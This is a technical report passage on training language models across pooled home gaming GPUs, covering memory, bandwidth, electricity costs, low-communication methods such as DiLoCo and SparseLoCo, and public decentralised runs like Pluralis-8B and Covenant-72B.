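A real training run of almost the same size suggests the rule's estimate is slightly low. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, trained Pluralis-8B, a model of 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens. The rule gives 2.6 × 10^22 operations, and they measured 3.1 × 10^22. The rule leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares each token with earlier ones, and this probably explains most of the difference.

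The assumed 40% is cautious for a card working alone. *Quartet II* (2026) reports that one RTX 5090 reached 92% of its 16-bit rating on a model of 1.1 billion parameters. Training mostly at 8 bits is faster. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*, sustained 192 to 238 teraflops per RTX 5090 this way, and estimated that the lower precision wasted only 2% of the computation. At those speeds, one card would finish the example in three to four years. However, they trained a smaller model than the one in the example, and their servers were joined by a 400-gigabit network.

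### Fitting the training state into memory

Training typically needs 16 bytes per parameter. The parameter and its gradient take two bytes each at 16 bits, a more precise copy of the parameter takes four, and the optimizer, which turns gradients into adjustments, keeps two running averages of four bytes each. The example model therefore needs 128 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of four RTX 5090s before counting any intermediate results.

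Developers can halve this by keeping everything at 16 bits. *Omni-Masked Gradient Descent* (2026) breaks down the memory used to train a 7-billion-parameter model on an RTX PRO 6000 workstation card. The parameters and gradients took 12.6 gigabytes each, the optimizer's averages 25.1 and everything else 14.7. The total was about 65 gigabytes, still twice what an RTX 5090 holds.

A gaming card can nevertheless train such a model by also using the computer's main memory. In *LLMQ*, Schultheis and Alistarh (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5060 Ti with 16 gigabytes. Their program keeps only about two layers on the card at a time, computing with one while it loads the next. It also discards most intermediate results and recalculates them during the backward pass. It uses about 54 gigabytes of main memory, which they describe as the limit of a high-end gaming PC. The card still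 reached 70% of its rated speed, because the slot that connects it to main memory carries tens of gigabytes per second.

Memory therefore does not rule out training an 8-billion-parameter model at home. But a single card is too slow, and dividing the work among many homes means sending data over far slower links.

### Copying the model: data parallelism

In the simplest arrangement, called data parallelism, each machine trains its own copy of the model on different text. At each training step, the machines average their gradients before updating any parameters, so the copies stay identical.

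The example's gradients take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per value. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second, and at that speed sending the gradients once takes 36 minutes. To average them the standard way, each machine sends about twice that much data, first to add up the gradients and then to share the totals, so each step takes 71 minutes of uploading.

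The number of steps depends on the batch, the amount of text the machines process between updates. With batches of 8.4 million tokens, the size used for Pluralis-8B, the run takes about 60,000 steps, and uploading takes eight years in total. A hundred RTX 5090s would do the arithmetic for each step in 48 seconds and then sit idle for more than an hour during the upload, so they would be busy about 1% of the time. Adding more cards would shorten only the 48 seconds. Faster connections would help much more. At one gigabit per second, the total upload time would fall to about six months.

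Epoch AI made the same calculation for a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model with 671 billion parameters, and arrived at 5,000 years. It assumed 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes 235,000 updates. Each update sends 32 bits per parameter twice over a 60-megabit link:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

The 5,000-year figure depends heavily on these assumptions. With 16-bit gradients and gigabit uploads, the same formula gives about 160 years. DeepSeek-V3 is also an unfavourable case, because it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37 billion parameters per token, so training it involves little arithmetic relative to the number of gradients shared. The run as described is also impossible, because each home would need more than 10 terabytes of memory for its copy. The figure is best read as a measure of how badly the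 simplest method suits the internet. Epoch AI calculates that a network using the same method could train a model of at most 600 million parameters if it had to synchronise in under ten minutes.

### Dividing the model: pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism divides a model's layers among a chain of machines, like the ten home computers that jointly served a model in the earlier example. In training, intermediate results, called activations, travel forward along the chain, and gradients then travel back. If the chain handled one piece of text at a time, all but one machine would be idle, so developers cut each batch into many small pieces and keep several moving through the chain at once.

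Suppose eight machines each hold a billion of the example's parameters, which take up a manageable 16 gigabytes per machine. Models of this size usually have layers about 4,096 numbers wide, so each token produces 4,096 activations, or 66 kilobits at 16 bits each, wherever one machine sends data to the next. For each token, a machine in the middle of the chain uploads this amount in the forward pass and the same amount in the backward pass, 131 kilobits in all. The upload takes 2.2 milliseconds at 60 megabits per second, while an RTX 5090 needs only 0.07 milliseconds for its share of the arithmetic. The card would be busy about 3% of the time, and keeping it fully busy would take an upload speed of 1.8 gigabits per second.

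The Pluralis-8B run had to overcome a similar imbalance. The model's layers are 5,120 wide, and Avraham and colleagues calculate that a passage of 4,096 tokens produces 671 megabits of activations at 32 bits. A 60-megabit-per-second connection would take 11 seconds to send them. The median machine run by outside contributors needed 0.28 seconds to process the activations.

Pipelines have an important advantage over simple data parallelism because extra machines reduce the traffic each one carries. Ninety-six RTX 5090s arranged in twelve chains, each handling a twelfth of the text, would need 2.9 years to send the activations and gradients for all 500 billion tokens. The twelve machines that hold the same layers must also keep their copies identical, but each has only a billion gradients to share, which adds about a year. The total of about four years is half as long as the hundred full copies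 would take, but still far longer than the 35 days the cards would need for the arithmetic alone.

Network delay matters less for training a model on pooled cards than for serving one. A forward and backward pass through eight machines takes fourteen hops, or 0.42 seconds at 30 milliseconds per hop. If enough pieces of text are moving through the chain at once, the machines lose that time only once per training step, which adds up to about seven hours over the whole run.

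Data centres also use tensor parallelism, which divides individual layers among several chips. The chips must exchange results after every one or two matrix multiplications, so developers use it only over very fast links such as NVLink, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) estimates that at 500 megabits per second, tensor parallelism would become practical only for layers more than 65,536 numbers wide, which is sixteen times the width in the example.

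### The square-cube law

Ryabinin and colleagues also found a reason to expect bigger models to be easier to train in a pipeline. In their simplified example, every machine multiplies two n-by-n matrices and sends the result onward. The multiplication takes on the order of n³ operations, but the result contains only n² numbers. Doubling n therefore means eight times as much arithmetic but only four times as much traffic. They call this the square-cube law, after the physical principle that an object's volume grows faster than its surface.

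In a language model, the amount of text in a batch need not grow with the width of the layers, so the exponents are lower, but the advantage is the same. Doubling the width quadruples a layer's parameters and the arithmetic per token but only doubles the activations, so each card has twice as long to send each bit. Ryabinin and colleagues report that some of the larger models can already train at full efficiency with only hundreds of megabits per second.

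The table applies the law to the example, with the same number of layers on each machine.

| Width of layers | Parameters per machine | Training memory per machine | Upload speed that keeps an RTX 5090 busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1 billion | 16 GB | 1.8 gigabits per second |
| 8,192 | 4 billion | 64 GB | 0.9 gigabits per second |
| 16,384 | 16 billion | 256 GB | 0.5 gigabits per second |

The required upload speed falls, but the required memory rises much faster, and only the top row fits in an RTX 5090's memory. This seriously limits how much the law helps gamers, because once a card's memory is full, wider models increase the traffic. A card that can hold only a billion parameters would have room for about one 8,192-wide layer instead of four layers half as wide. It would do the same arithmetic per token but send twice as many activations, so it would need an upload speed of 3.7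 gigabits per second.

Avraham and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that training over the internet gets easier as models grow. They acknowledge that limited memory would force a network to split a larger model among more machines, which they expect to slow the improvement. But their calculation assumes that each machine holds a fixed number of layers, so its memory must grow as the layers get larger. Their system postpones this problem by moving the optimizer's data to main memory, which lets a card hold several times as many parameters.

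Faster cards also need faster connections. If arithmetic speed rises 16-fold and memory 5.7-fold by 2036, as the steeper trends above imply, a machine in the first row would need about 5 gigabits per second to stay busy, even if it held 5.7 times as many layers.

### What the electricity and the cards cost

For a network that pays its members, the cost of training matters as much as the time. A chip's rated power doesn't include the electricity used by the other equipment it needs. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that training the base version of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, took 246,513 H100-hours and an estimated 315,366 kilowatt-hours, or 1.28 kilowatt-hours for each hour that one chip ran. The chip used slightly less than half of that, and the rest went to other parts of the server, cooling and the building.

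The table uses that figure for the H100 and adds 100 watts to the RTX 5090's 575 for the rest of a home computer. It assumes that both chips run constantly for four years at 40% of their rated speed. The electricity prices are round figures for a household and a large industrial customer. The RTX 5090 costs $1,999 and the H100 costs $26,000, as before.

| Training the example model | RTX 5090 at home | H100 in a data centre |
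|---|---|---|
| Hours of work for one chip | 79,600 | 16,800 |
| Electricity (kilowatt-hours) | 53,700 | 21,500 |
| Kilowatt-hours per 10^18 operations | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Price per kilowatt-hour | $0.15 | $0.08 |
| Cost of electricity | $8,100 | $1,700 |
| Share of the chip's price | $4,500 | $12,500 |
| Total | $12,600 | $14,200 |

The energy figures are plausible when checked against Noor's. Training Noor's four main models took about 2.2 × 10^22 operations by the 6ND rule, slightly fewer than in the example, and used 41.6 megawatt-hours.

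On these assumptions the gaming card is about a tenth cheaper, because its low price more than makes up for its electricity costs. That advantage disappears if the card costs more than about $2,700. At the $6,200 asked for one RTX 5090 in the autumn, the total would be about $22,100. The H100 is also an old chip, and the same calculation for NVIDIA's newer GB300, with overheads scaled in proportion, gives a total of about $9,400.

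Luo and colleagues reached a much more favourable result for gaming cards. They estimated that an RTX 5090 costs $0.31 an hour to own and power, and compared that with the $4.00 an hour a customer pays to rent an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. At those prices, they calculated, the gaming card does 2.7 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per dollar. The rental price includes the owner's profit, so the comparison doesn't show that gaming cards are cheaper than the chips a large AI company owns. It is useful for a university laboratory that can buy gaming cards but would have to rent anything better.

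If someone already has the card for games and would keep it anyway, its purchase price doesn't count. The example then costs $8,100 in electricity, which is 43% less than on H100s and 14% less than on GB300s. Training in winter costs even less in a home with electric heaters, because the computer's heat replaces some of theirs, but training in summer costs more in a home with air conditioning.

The electricity costs the owner about 10 cents an hour, averaged over the 79,600 hours. A company using H100s would pay about 18 cents for the same work, and one using GB300s about 12. A network competing with GB300s could therefore offer gamers a profit of about two cents an hour, before paying for its own staff and servers.

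Even that margin depends on pooled cards working as efficiently as chips in a data centre. If a card draws full power but does useful work at only 23% of its rating, its electricity alone costs as much as the whole job on H100s. Pluralis-8B averaged 24%, although cards draw less than full power while waiting for data. Households that pay more than about 26 cents per kilowatt-hour, as many in Europe do, would also lose the advantage over H100s.

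### Why a different method changes the answer

The eight years of uploading come from multiplying the number of gradients by the bits in each and by the number of times the machines exchange them. The hardware doesn't determine any of these numbers. If the machines synchronised once every hundred steps and sent 4 bits per gradient, uploading would take about a week. Pluralis-8B, whose developers cut the traffic in other ways, finished training in 40 days.

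Calculated limits for data centres have also changed greatly when researchers changed an assumption. Epoch AI estimated that training runs beyond about 2 × 10^28 operations could not use their chips efficiently if they had to finish within three months, because moving data would take longer than the arithmetic. The estimate depended on how large a batch can grow before adding more text stops helping. Another study suggested that batches could grow faster with the amount of training data than Epoch AI had assumed, and using its formula raised the limit about 150-fold, to 3 × 10^30. Larger batches would also help home networks, since doubling the batch halves the number of times the machines have to synchronise.

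These savings may make training less effective, which the calculations don't account for. Copies of a model that train separately for a hundred steps drift apart, and rounding a gradient to 4 bits makes it less accurate. The model may then need more text to reach the same quality, or never reach it, in which case 6ND understates the compute required. Only experiments that compare such methods with ordinary training can measure the size of this effect.

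## Training methods that communicate less, in controlled experiments

In one test on a model of 512 million parameters, eight nodes sent about 900 times less data than ordinary training requires and produced a model almost as good. Other experiments since 2023 have found similar savings with a small loss of quality. They mostly used models of ten billion parameters or fewer, on at most 64 nodes and usually inside data centres, so they are stronger evidence that the methods work than that thousands of gamers could use them.

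### Taking hundreds of steps alone

The best-known form of local-step training is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each node starts with the same copy of the model and trains it on its own text for up to 500 steps without contacting the others. It then works out how far each parameter has moved and shares these changes. A second optimizer, called the outer optimizer, combines them into one update of the shared model:

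average change: Δ = average over all nodes of (old parameters − node's parameters)

momentum: m = β × previous m + Δ

new parameters = old parameters − α × (Δ + β × m)

Here α sets the size of the update. The momentum term m carries forward part of the earlier updates, so the shared model keeps moving in directions that have helped for several rounds. Every node then starts another round from the new parameters.

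In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested the method mainly on a 150-million-parameter model. They trained it normally for 24,000 steps, then for 64,000 more on eight nodes that synchronised every 500 steps. They measured perplexity, a model's uncertainty about the next token, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, while ordinary data parallelism reached 15.30 with the same amount of computation and 500 times as much communication. However, they tuned only the outer optimizer, so the ordinary run may not have been at its best. Doing the same amount of computation in sequence, with eight times as many steps, gave 14.72 but took eight times as long.

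The method was fairly robust in these tests. Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Giving the nodes text on different subjects from one another barely changed the final result.

Local steps would largely solve the traffic problem in the earlier example, a model of 8 billion parameters on a hundred RTX 5090s. If the cards made their 71-minute upload only once every 500 steps, they would be busy about 85% of the time instead of 1%. But each home would need a full copy of the model, and DiLoCo also stores the old parameters and the momentum. Storing these at 32 bits per value would raise the memory requirement from 128 gigabytes to 192. A computer can keep the extra data in main memory between rounds, but few gaming computers have that much memory of any kind.

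*OpenDiLoCo* (2024) describes a replication with open software, including a run across three countries. It reports that eight nodes were inefficient early in training, and that after 44,000 steps their model was significantly worse than one trained with ordinary data parallelism for the same number of steps. Four nodes made better use of their computing power.

### What extra nodes cost

Adding more nodes soon brings little benefit. In the 2023 tests, going from 8 nodes to 64 used eight times as much computation and text but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

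Charles, Teston and colleagues measured the effect more carefully in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). They trained models of 35 million to 10 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, and split that text among one, two, four or eight nodes that synchronised every 30 steps. The table shows the change in loss (the average prediction error) compared with ordinary data parallelism. A positive number means a worse model.

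| Parameters | 2 nodes | 4 nodes | 8 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.18% | +0.18% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.19% | +0.29% | not tested |

The penalty grows with the number of nodes and mostly shrinks as the model gets bigger. Large batches also hurt DiLoCo less than ordinary training, which they hurt considerably. That helps a big network, because every node needs some text to work on at each step.

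Epoch AI estimates from these results that going from one node to eight lowers model quality as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in nodes had the same effect, a network of 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much computation as a centralised run to produce an equally good model. Epoch AI itself calls this extrapolation from eight nodes naive.

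The factor of six could easily be wrong in either direction. Charles and colleagues fitted a formula in which loss is proportional to N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116, where N is the number of parameters and M the number of nodes. They increased the training text in proportion to the model's size, so computation grows as N². Holding the loss constant then requires computation to grow as M^0.24, which gives a factor of nearly nine at 10,000 nodes. The factor might be smaller for a very large model, since the penalty tends to shrink with size. But the curves that Charles and colleagues fitted to their smaller models suggested that DiLoCo on four nodes would catch up with ordinary training at about 4 billion parameters, and in the actual runs it was still slightly behind at both 4 billion and 10 billion.

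Even a modest increase in computation matters when electricity is the main cost. By Epoch AI's rule, training across a hundred nodes takes about 2.5 times as much computation. For the example model, that would raise the electricity bill on home cards from $8,100 to about $20,000, more than the whole job costs on H100s. This is a strong reason to keep the number of separate copies of the model low, which a network can do by having several machines share each copy.

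### Sending less at each exchange

Even when machines exchange data less often, each exchange may still contain too much data. Charles and colleagues simulated data centres training a 10-billion-parameter model and found that, even with 300 local steps between exchanges, keeping the chips busy half the time required a link of 500 megabits per second. Home machines could manage with a slower link because they would take longer over each step, but 500 megabits per second is about eight times a typical home upload speed.

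*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) changed the method in three ways. It divided the model into fragments of three layers and synchronised one fragment at a time, which spread the traffic out. The nodes kept training while a fragment's update was in transit, then blended the update with their own newer values. They also sent each parameter's change in 4 bits.

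On a model of one billion parameters trained on 250 billion tokens, these changes cut the data exchanged from 4,418 terabytes to 11. This is a factor of 400, as expected from exchanging data a hundred times less often and using a quarter of the bits. The loss was 2.45 with either method. The researchers estimated that the run would take under nine hours at one gigabit per second, compared with 1,097 hours for ordinary data parallelism. However, the comparison used only two nodes, and the researchers said that scaling to more nodes was the most important next step.

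A later attempt to use part of the method failed. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model in which the nodes kept training during synchronisation but exchanged the whole model at once. Training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another. The full method seems to tolerate the delay because it synchronises the model in fragments. Training during synchronisation also saved little time on slow links, since it can hide at most about five steps' worth of waiting.

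SparseLoCo, from the company Covenant AI and its academic partners, cuts the traffic further by sending only the largest changes. Douillard and colleagues had tried this and found it significantly worse than using fewer bits. The difference is that SparseLoCo keeps a record of what it leaves out:

1. After its local steps, each node adds its new changes to 95% of the remainder from earlier rounds.
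2. It divides the result into blocks of 4,096 values, picks the largest in each block and rounds them to 2 bits.
3. It sends those values and subtracts them from its record, leaving a new remainder.
4. All nodes average what they receive and update the model.

Small changes in a consistent direction add up in the remainder until they are large enough to send. The remainder also works much like DiLoCo's momentum, which SparseLoCo drops.

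*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) compared SparseLoCo with other methods on eight nodes. Each run trained a 512-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens. In the DiLoCo and SparseLoCo runs, the nodes took 15 local steps between exchanges. DeMo, an older method, compresses the changes but sends them at every step. Total communication is the message size multiplied by the number of exchanges.

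| Method | Share of values sent | Message (MB) | Exchanges | Total (GB) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 100% | 1,020 | 2,445 | 2,490 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 512 | 163 | 84 | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 0.78% | 10 | 2,445 | 24 | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 17 | 163 | 2.8 | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 5.5 | 163 | 0.9 | 2.79 |

Making up the difference in loss would take very roughly 10% more computation for the better SparseLoCo run and 70% more for DiLoCo, estimated from the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted for ordinary training. Sarfi and colleagues report that SparseLoCo kept its advantage over DiLoCo on models of up to 2 billion parameters. Covenant AI runs a network that depends on the method, so it has an interest in the result, but it has also used SparseLoCo on a far larger model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run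 with 72 billion parameters, 30 local steps and messages more than 146 times smaller than uncompressed ones. Each value in those messages took 2 bits, and its position in the block took another 12.

With SparseLoCo, the amount each node downloads grows with the number of nodes, a weakness that doesn't show up in a test with eight nodes. Different nodes pick different values to send, so each node normally has to download every other node's message. For a model of 8 billion parameters, a message at the 3.12% setting would be about 270 megabytes. With a thousand nodes, each would have to download about 270 gigabytes per round, which would take three hours at 200 megabits per second. A central server could add up the messages first, but the network would then depend on that server.

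All these methods assume a node can hold the whole model. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) shows how to apply SparseLoCo separately to each stage of a pipeline, so that machines exchange changes only for the layers they hold. But activations still have to pass from stage to stage for every token.

### Passing less between pipeline stages

Subspace networks shrink those activations about a hundredfold. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, 5,120 of them in Pluralis-8B, and every layer adds its results to those numbers. A subspace network restricts what the layers can add, so that about 51 numbers are enough to describe their combined additions. The sending machine transmits those 51 numbers, and the receiving machine reconstructs the full list exactly.

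If a drone has to stay on one straight wire, one number gives its exact position, while a free-flying drone needs three. No information is lost in transmission, but the drone on the wire can reach fewer places. A subspace network similarly gives up some of the model's freedom. Pluralis-8B has the layout of a model with about 12 billion parameters, but training can adjust only 8.6 billion.

In the original version of the method, the computer stored full-sized layers and pushed them back into the permitted space after every step. Avraham and colleagues built the restriction into the layers themselves, which made the middle stages about 35% smaller and the first stage about half the size. They compared the two versions on a model of about one billion parameters for roughly 10,000 steps, with 51-fold compression. Both loss curves matched that of a centralised reference run. The new version also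 avoided the original's sudden jumps in gradient size early in training.

In the earlier pipeline of eight machines, a hundredfold reduction would lower the upload speed each card needs from 1.8 gigabits per second to 18 megabits, well below the typical home upload speed of 60. Larger models may allow more compression, since the one-billion-parameter model needed 40 numbers per token and Pluralis-8B needed only 51, although its lists are 2.5 times as long. Avraham and colleagues don't claim a general rule from two models.

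### Averaging a few weights at a time

Machines that hold the same pipeline stage must also keep their copies similar. Sparse parameter averaging does this by exchanging parameters, or weights, instead of gradients. Weights change only slightly at each step, so an average from a few steps ago is still useful, whereas a gradient can change sharply between steps and is soon out of date.

In the version that Avraham and colleagues used, each machine trains on its own and shares 5% of its weights every 20 steps. It shares a different 5% each time, so the machines average each weight once every 400 steps. This cuts traffic by a factor of 400 compared with sending every weight at every step. One layer of Pluralis-8B has about 310 million parameters, or about 10 gigabits at 32 bits each. Sharing 5% of them means sending half a gigabit, which takes 2.5 seconds at 200 megabits per second.

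The exchange runs in the background, so a machine may have taken several more steps by the time the average arrives. To keep that progress, the machine subtracts the weights it originally sent from the average and adds the difference to its current weights.

When all copies of a pipeline stage are identical, gradients can go back through any of them. Sparse averaging lets the copies' weights drift slightly apart, so a machine other than the one used on the way forward calculates the wrong gradient. Avraham and colleagues tested this with eight copies of each stage in a model of about one billion parameters. After 8,000 steps, the loss was about 0.4 higher when gradients could go back through a different machine. That is several times the gap between any two methods in the SparseLoCo comparison, so the team now sends gradients back through the same machines whenever possible.

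Sparse averaging also limits how many copies a network can have. Avraham and colleagues chose not to add machines to the busiest stage of Pluralis-8B because more copies would have increased the risk of drift. The extra machines could have let the network process more text per second, but the researchers expected slower learning to outweigh that gain.

### Slow and unreliable machines

Home computers vary in speed, and their owners can switch them off at any time. Avraham and colleagues studied both problems with a one-billion-parameter model in a four-stage pipeline, using up to 16 machines per stage. Every machine had the same GPU, an NVIDIA L40S, so they created differences in speed by slowing some of the network links until the fastest machine in a stage processed up to ten times as much text as the slowest.

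The loss generally followed that of a run with equal machines and no departures, even though machines joined about 87 times and left about as often. The researchers then added 36 machines with a network delay of 80 milliseconds. Some averaging rounds took more than four and a half minutes, and seven of the new machines dropped out after repeated failures. Learning slowed during this period but recovered afterwards.

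A second test kept the speeds equal and made some machines fail during averaging, either by not responding or by disconnecting partway through. Learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the expected machines completed the averaging rounds, and it sped up again once the faulty machines were gone. The 85% figure is a rough guide because it comes from one run on one small model. Avraham and colleagues responded to the slowdown with a strict rule that removes a machine after two failures in any three rounds.

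That rule suits people who leave a computer running for days better than gamers who lend their cards between games, because every card that joins also has to catch up before it can contribute. In the system used for Pluralis-8B, catching up takes 500 steps, or about seven hours at that run's pace of 50 seconds per step. A card that is free for only eight hours a night would spend most of that time catching up.

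### Why reinforcement learning needs less communication

After a model has learned from ordinary text, developers usually improve it with reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. This work is easier to spread over distant machines because the model can write attempts in one place and be trained in another.

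The machines that write attempts don't need to exchange gradients. They download the model's parameters and send back text, and an attempt of 10,000 tokens is only about 40 kilobytes. They can also use slightly old parameters. According to Epoch AI, attempts often come from a version two to five updates behind. A machine can therefore keep writing while it waits for a new version, which is called asynchronous reinforcement learning.

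Writing attempts also takes more GPU hours than adjusting the parameters. Adjusting the parameters requires more arithmetic, but memory bandwidth limits the speed of writing. Developers can increase writing's share of the work further by discarding problems on which every attempt scored the same, since the model learns nothing from them. In one public run that used this filter, the machines writing attempts did four times as much computation as those doing the training.

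Such work suits gaming cards, which have relatively high memory bandwidth and can generate several attempts in one batch. The main obstacles are memory and download time. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes, twice the memory of an RTX 5090, and takes 43 minutes to download at 200 megabits per second. At 4.5 bits per parameter, it would fit on the card and download in 12 minutes, but the attempts would then come from a slightly different model than the one being trained.

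In reinforcement learning, scattered home cards can generate the text, but a group of well-connected machines still has to adjust the parameters, and someone has to train the original model first. The case for using home cards this way is based on how the work divides and on public runs. It lacks side-by-side comparisons like those for DiLoCo.

### Training in less memory

Home users could avoid much of this communication if one card could train a larger model. Keeping most of the model in the computer's main memory, as in the earlier example, saves VRAM, but a single card would still take years to do the arithmetic.

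*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a method that lets each machine train part of a model independently. In normal training, an early layer can't adjust its parameters until gradients have come back through all the later layers. BlockTrain divides the model into blocks and gives each its own training task. The block receives some text and a version of the correct continuation with random noise added, and learns to recover the original continuation. Some blocks are trained with heavy noise and others with light noise. To produce text, the finished model starts from pure noise and passes it through the blocks in order, and each block removes some of the noise.

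Toth and Oprisa, who work for a company developing the system, tested this method on a small model that predicts text one byte at a time. With three blocks of four layers each, the loss was 1.359, compared with about 1.32 for normal training. Each machine used only a few gigabytes of memory. They say the method cuts optimizer memory by a factor of about 500, but they compare one block with a far larger model than the one they tested. Training one block of three at a time cuts it by a factor of roughly three.

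More blocks would save more memory but increase the loss. In shorter runs with about twelve layers in total, the loss rose from 2.196 with three blocks to 2.728 with twelve. BlockTrain also depends on updates arriving in time. In a simulated network, the loss was almost the same with 86% of updates (1.913) as with all of them (1.910), but it rose to 2.160 with 61% and 2.290 with 22%. Results from a byte-level model of this size are weak evidence about models that people would want to use.

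### Real networks and combined methods

Most of these experiments simulated slow connections or counted the data that nodes would have sent. Both approaches are reasonable for measuring model quality, because the final model depends on which updates the nodes exchange and when, regardless of connection speed. They provide little evidence about the effects of failed transfers, firewalls and connections whose speed changes from hour to hour.

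A few small tests have used real networks. In *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium and a one-billion-parameter Llama model across several universities, with a cloud server collecting the updates. Training was stable, but they describe the results as preliminary, and university networks are usually much better than home ones. Toth and Oprisa also trained their small model on three machines over the public internet.

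Epoch AI calculates that a run using DiLoCo and 8-bit messages could train a model eight times as large if it switched to 4 bits and sent only a quarter of the values. Since larger models also need more text, such a run could use about 64 times as much computation. These estimates assume that the savings from each method multiply and that the model's quality doesn't suffer. Epoch AI expects many of the techniques to work together, but acknowledges that developers have yet to test many of them together or at scale, and that some won't work.

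Two combinations have already failed. Training during synchronisation broke down without fragments, and Sarfi and colleagues found that sending only the largest changes worked badly with DiLoCo's usual momentum. Pluralis-8B combined subspace networks with sparse averaging, and its loss stayed close to that of a reference run in a data centre. But the reference run also used both methods, so the comparison measures the effect of unreliable, scattered machines. It does not show how much better a model trained with neither method would have been.

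## What pooled machines have trained and served in public

Two earlier projects, Folding@home and the cryptocurrency Ethereum, recruited far more home graphics cards than any AI training network has. Folding@home relied on volunteers, while Ethereum paid its members. The largest public training runs have instead pooled data-centre chips. In the run that comes closest to testing gaming cards, those cards did at most the work of about three H100s.

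### Folding@home and Ethereum

Folding@home is a project that uses volunteers' idle computers to simulate how proteins move, which helps researchers look for drugs. In early 2020 it began to study the virus that causes Covid-19, and it grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million. At its peak, according to Epoch AI, it did 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. At that speed, a network would do about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, roughly the scale of GPT-4's training.

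A million volunteers joined the project within weeks because of an emergency, although they earned nothing and paid for their own electricity. Goodwill was not enough to keep most of them for long, and within a few years the project had lost more than nine-tenths of its peak capacity.

Ethereum kept its several million graphics cards for longer because it paid their owners, though owners stay in a paid network only while the pay exceeds the cost of electricity. Miners raced to guess a number that passed a mathematical test, and the winner of each round received new currency. In September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that needs almost no computation. The miners' income from it stopped at once, and many sold their cards.

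Folding@home's simulations and cryptocurrency mining are much easier to divide among machines than training is. Folding@home can run thousands of simulations side by side, each from a different starting position. A home computer works on its piece for hours and sends back a small file, and if it goes offline, the project gives the piece to someone else. Miners' guesses are also independent of one another. In training, however, each step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. Hugging Face's *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200, one GPU at a time* describes a workaround in which volunteers take turns training the model and pass it on. The machines never have to wait for each other's data, but only one card works at a time, so the run is no faster than that card.

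### The largest runs used data-centre chips

The table lists the main public runs. Most of the figures come from Lidin and colleagues, Epoch AI and Pluralis' *What is Agora?* The operation counts for Consilience, Covenant-72B, Node0 and Pluralis-13B are estimates that assume six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Hardware | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
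| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | up to 112 H100s | approved participants |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | reinforcement learning | – | more than 800 nodes | anyone |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | data-centre chips | approved participants |
| Node0-7.5B (2025) | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 | more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs | anyone |
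| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | at least eight B200s per participant | anyone |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | gaming, workstation and server cards | anyone who met the entry requirements |
| Pluralis-13B (2026) | 13 billion | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10^21 | home cards and cloud machines | anyone who met the entry requirements |

The three largest pretraining runs, Covenant-72B, Consilience and INTELLECT-1, all used data-centre hardware. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on H100s in up to 14 groups of eight. Nous Research trained Consilience on its own network, Psyche. In *Democratizing AI*, it planned to begin with approved participants and open the network later. The company has since used Psyche to refine Hermes 4.3, a 36-billion-parameter model, on machines that *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes as spread throughout data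 centres.

Anyone could in principle help train Covenant-72B, but each participant needed a server with at least eight B200s, which costs several hundred thousand dollars. One such server has the same 16-bit rating as about 86 RTX 5090s. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* puts the number of participants at about 20, while BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) gives more than 70. Both could be right if more than 70 took part overall but only about 20 at any one time. Twenty eight-GPU servers would have a combined rating of 3.6 × 10^17 operations per second, equal to about 360 H100s.

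In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated the network's effective throughput at 9 × 10^17 operations per second, about 1/300 of what a leading data centre could achieve. That estimate looks too high, because at that speed Covenant AI would have finished the whole run in six days. Some participants used more than eight chips, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

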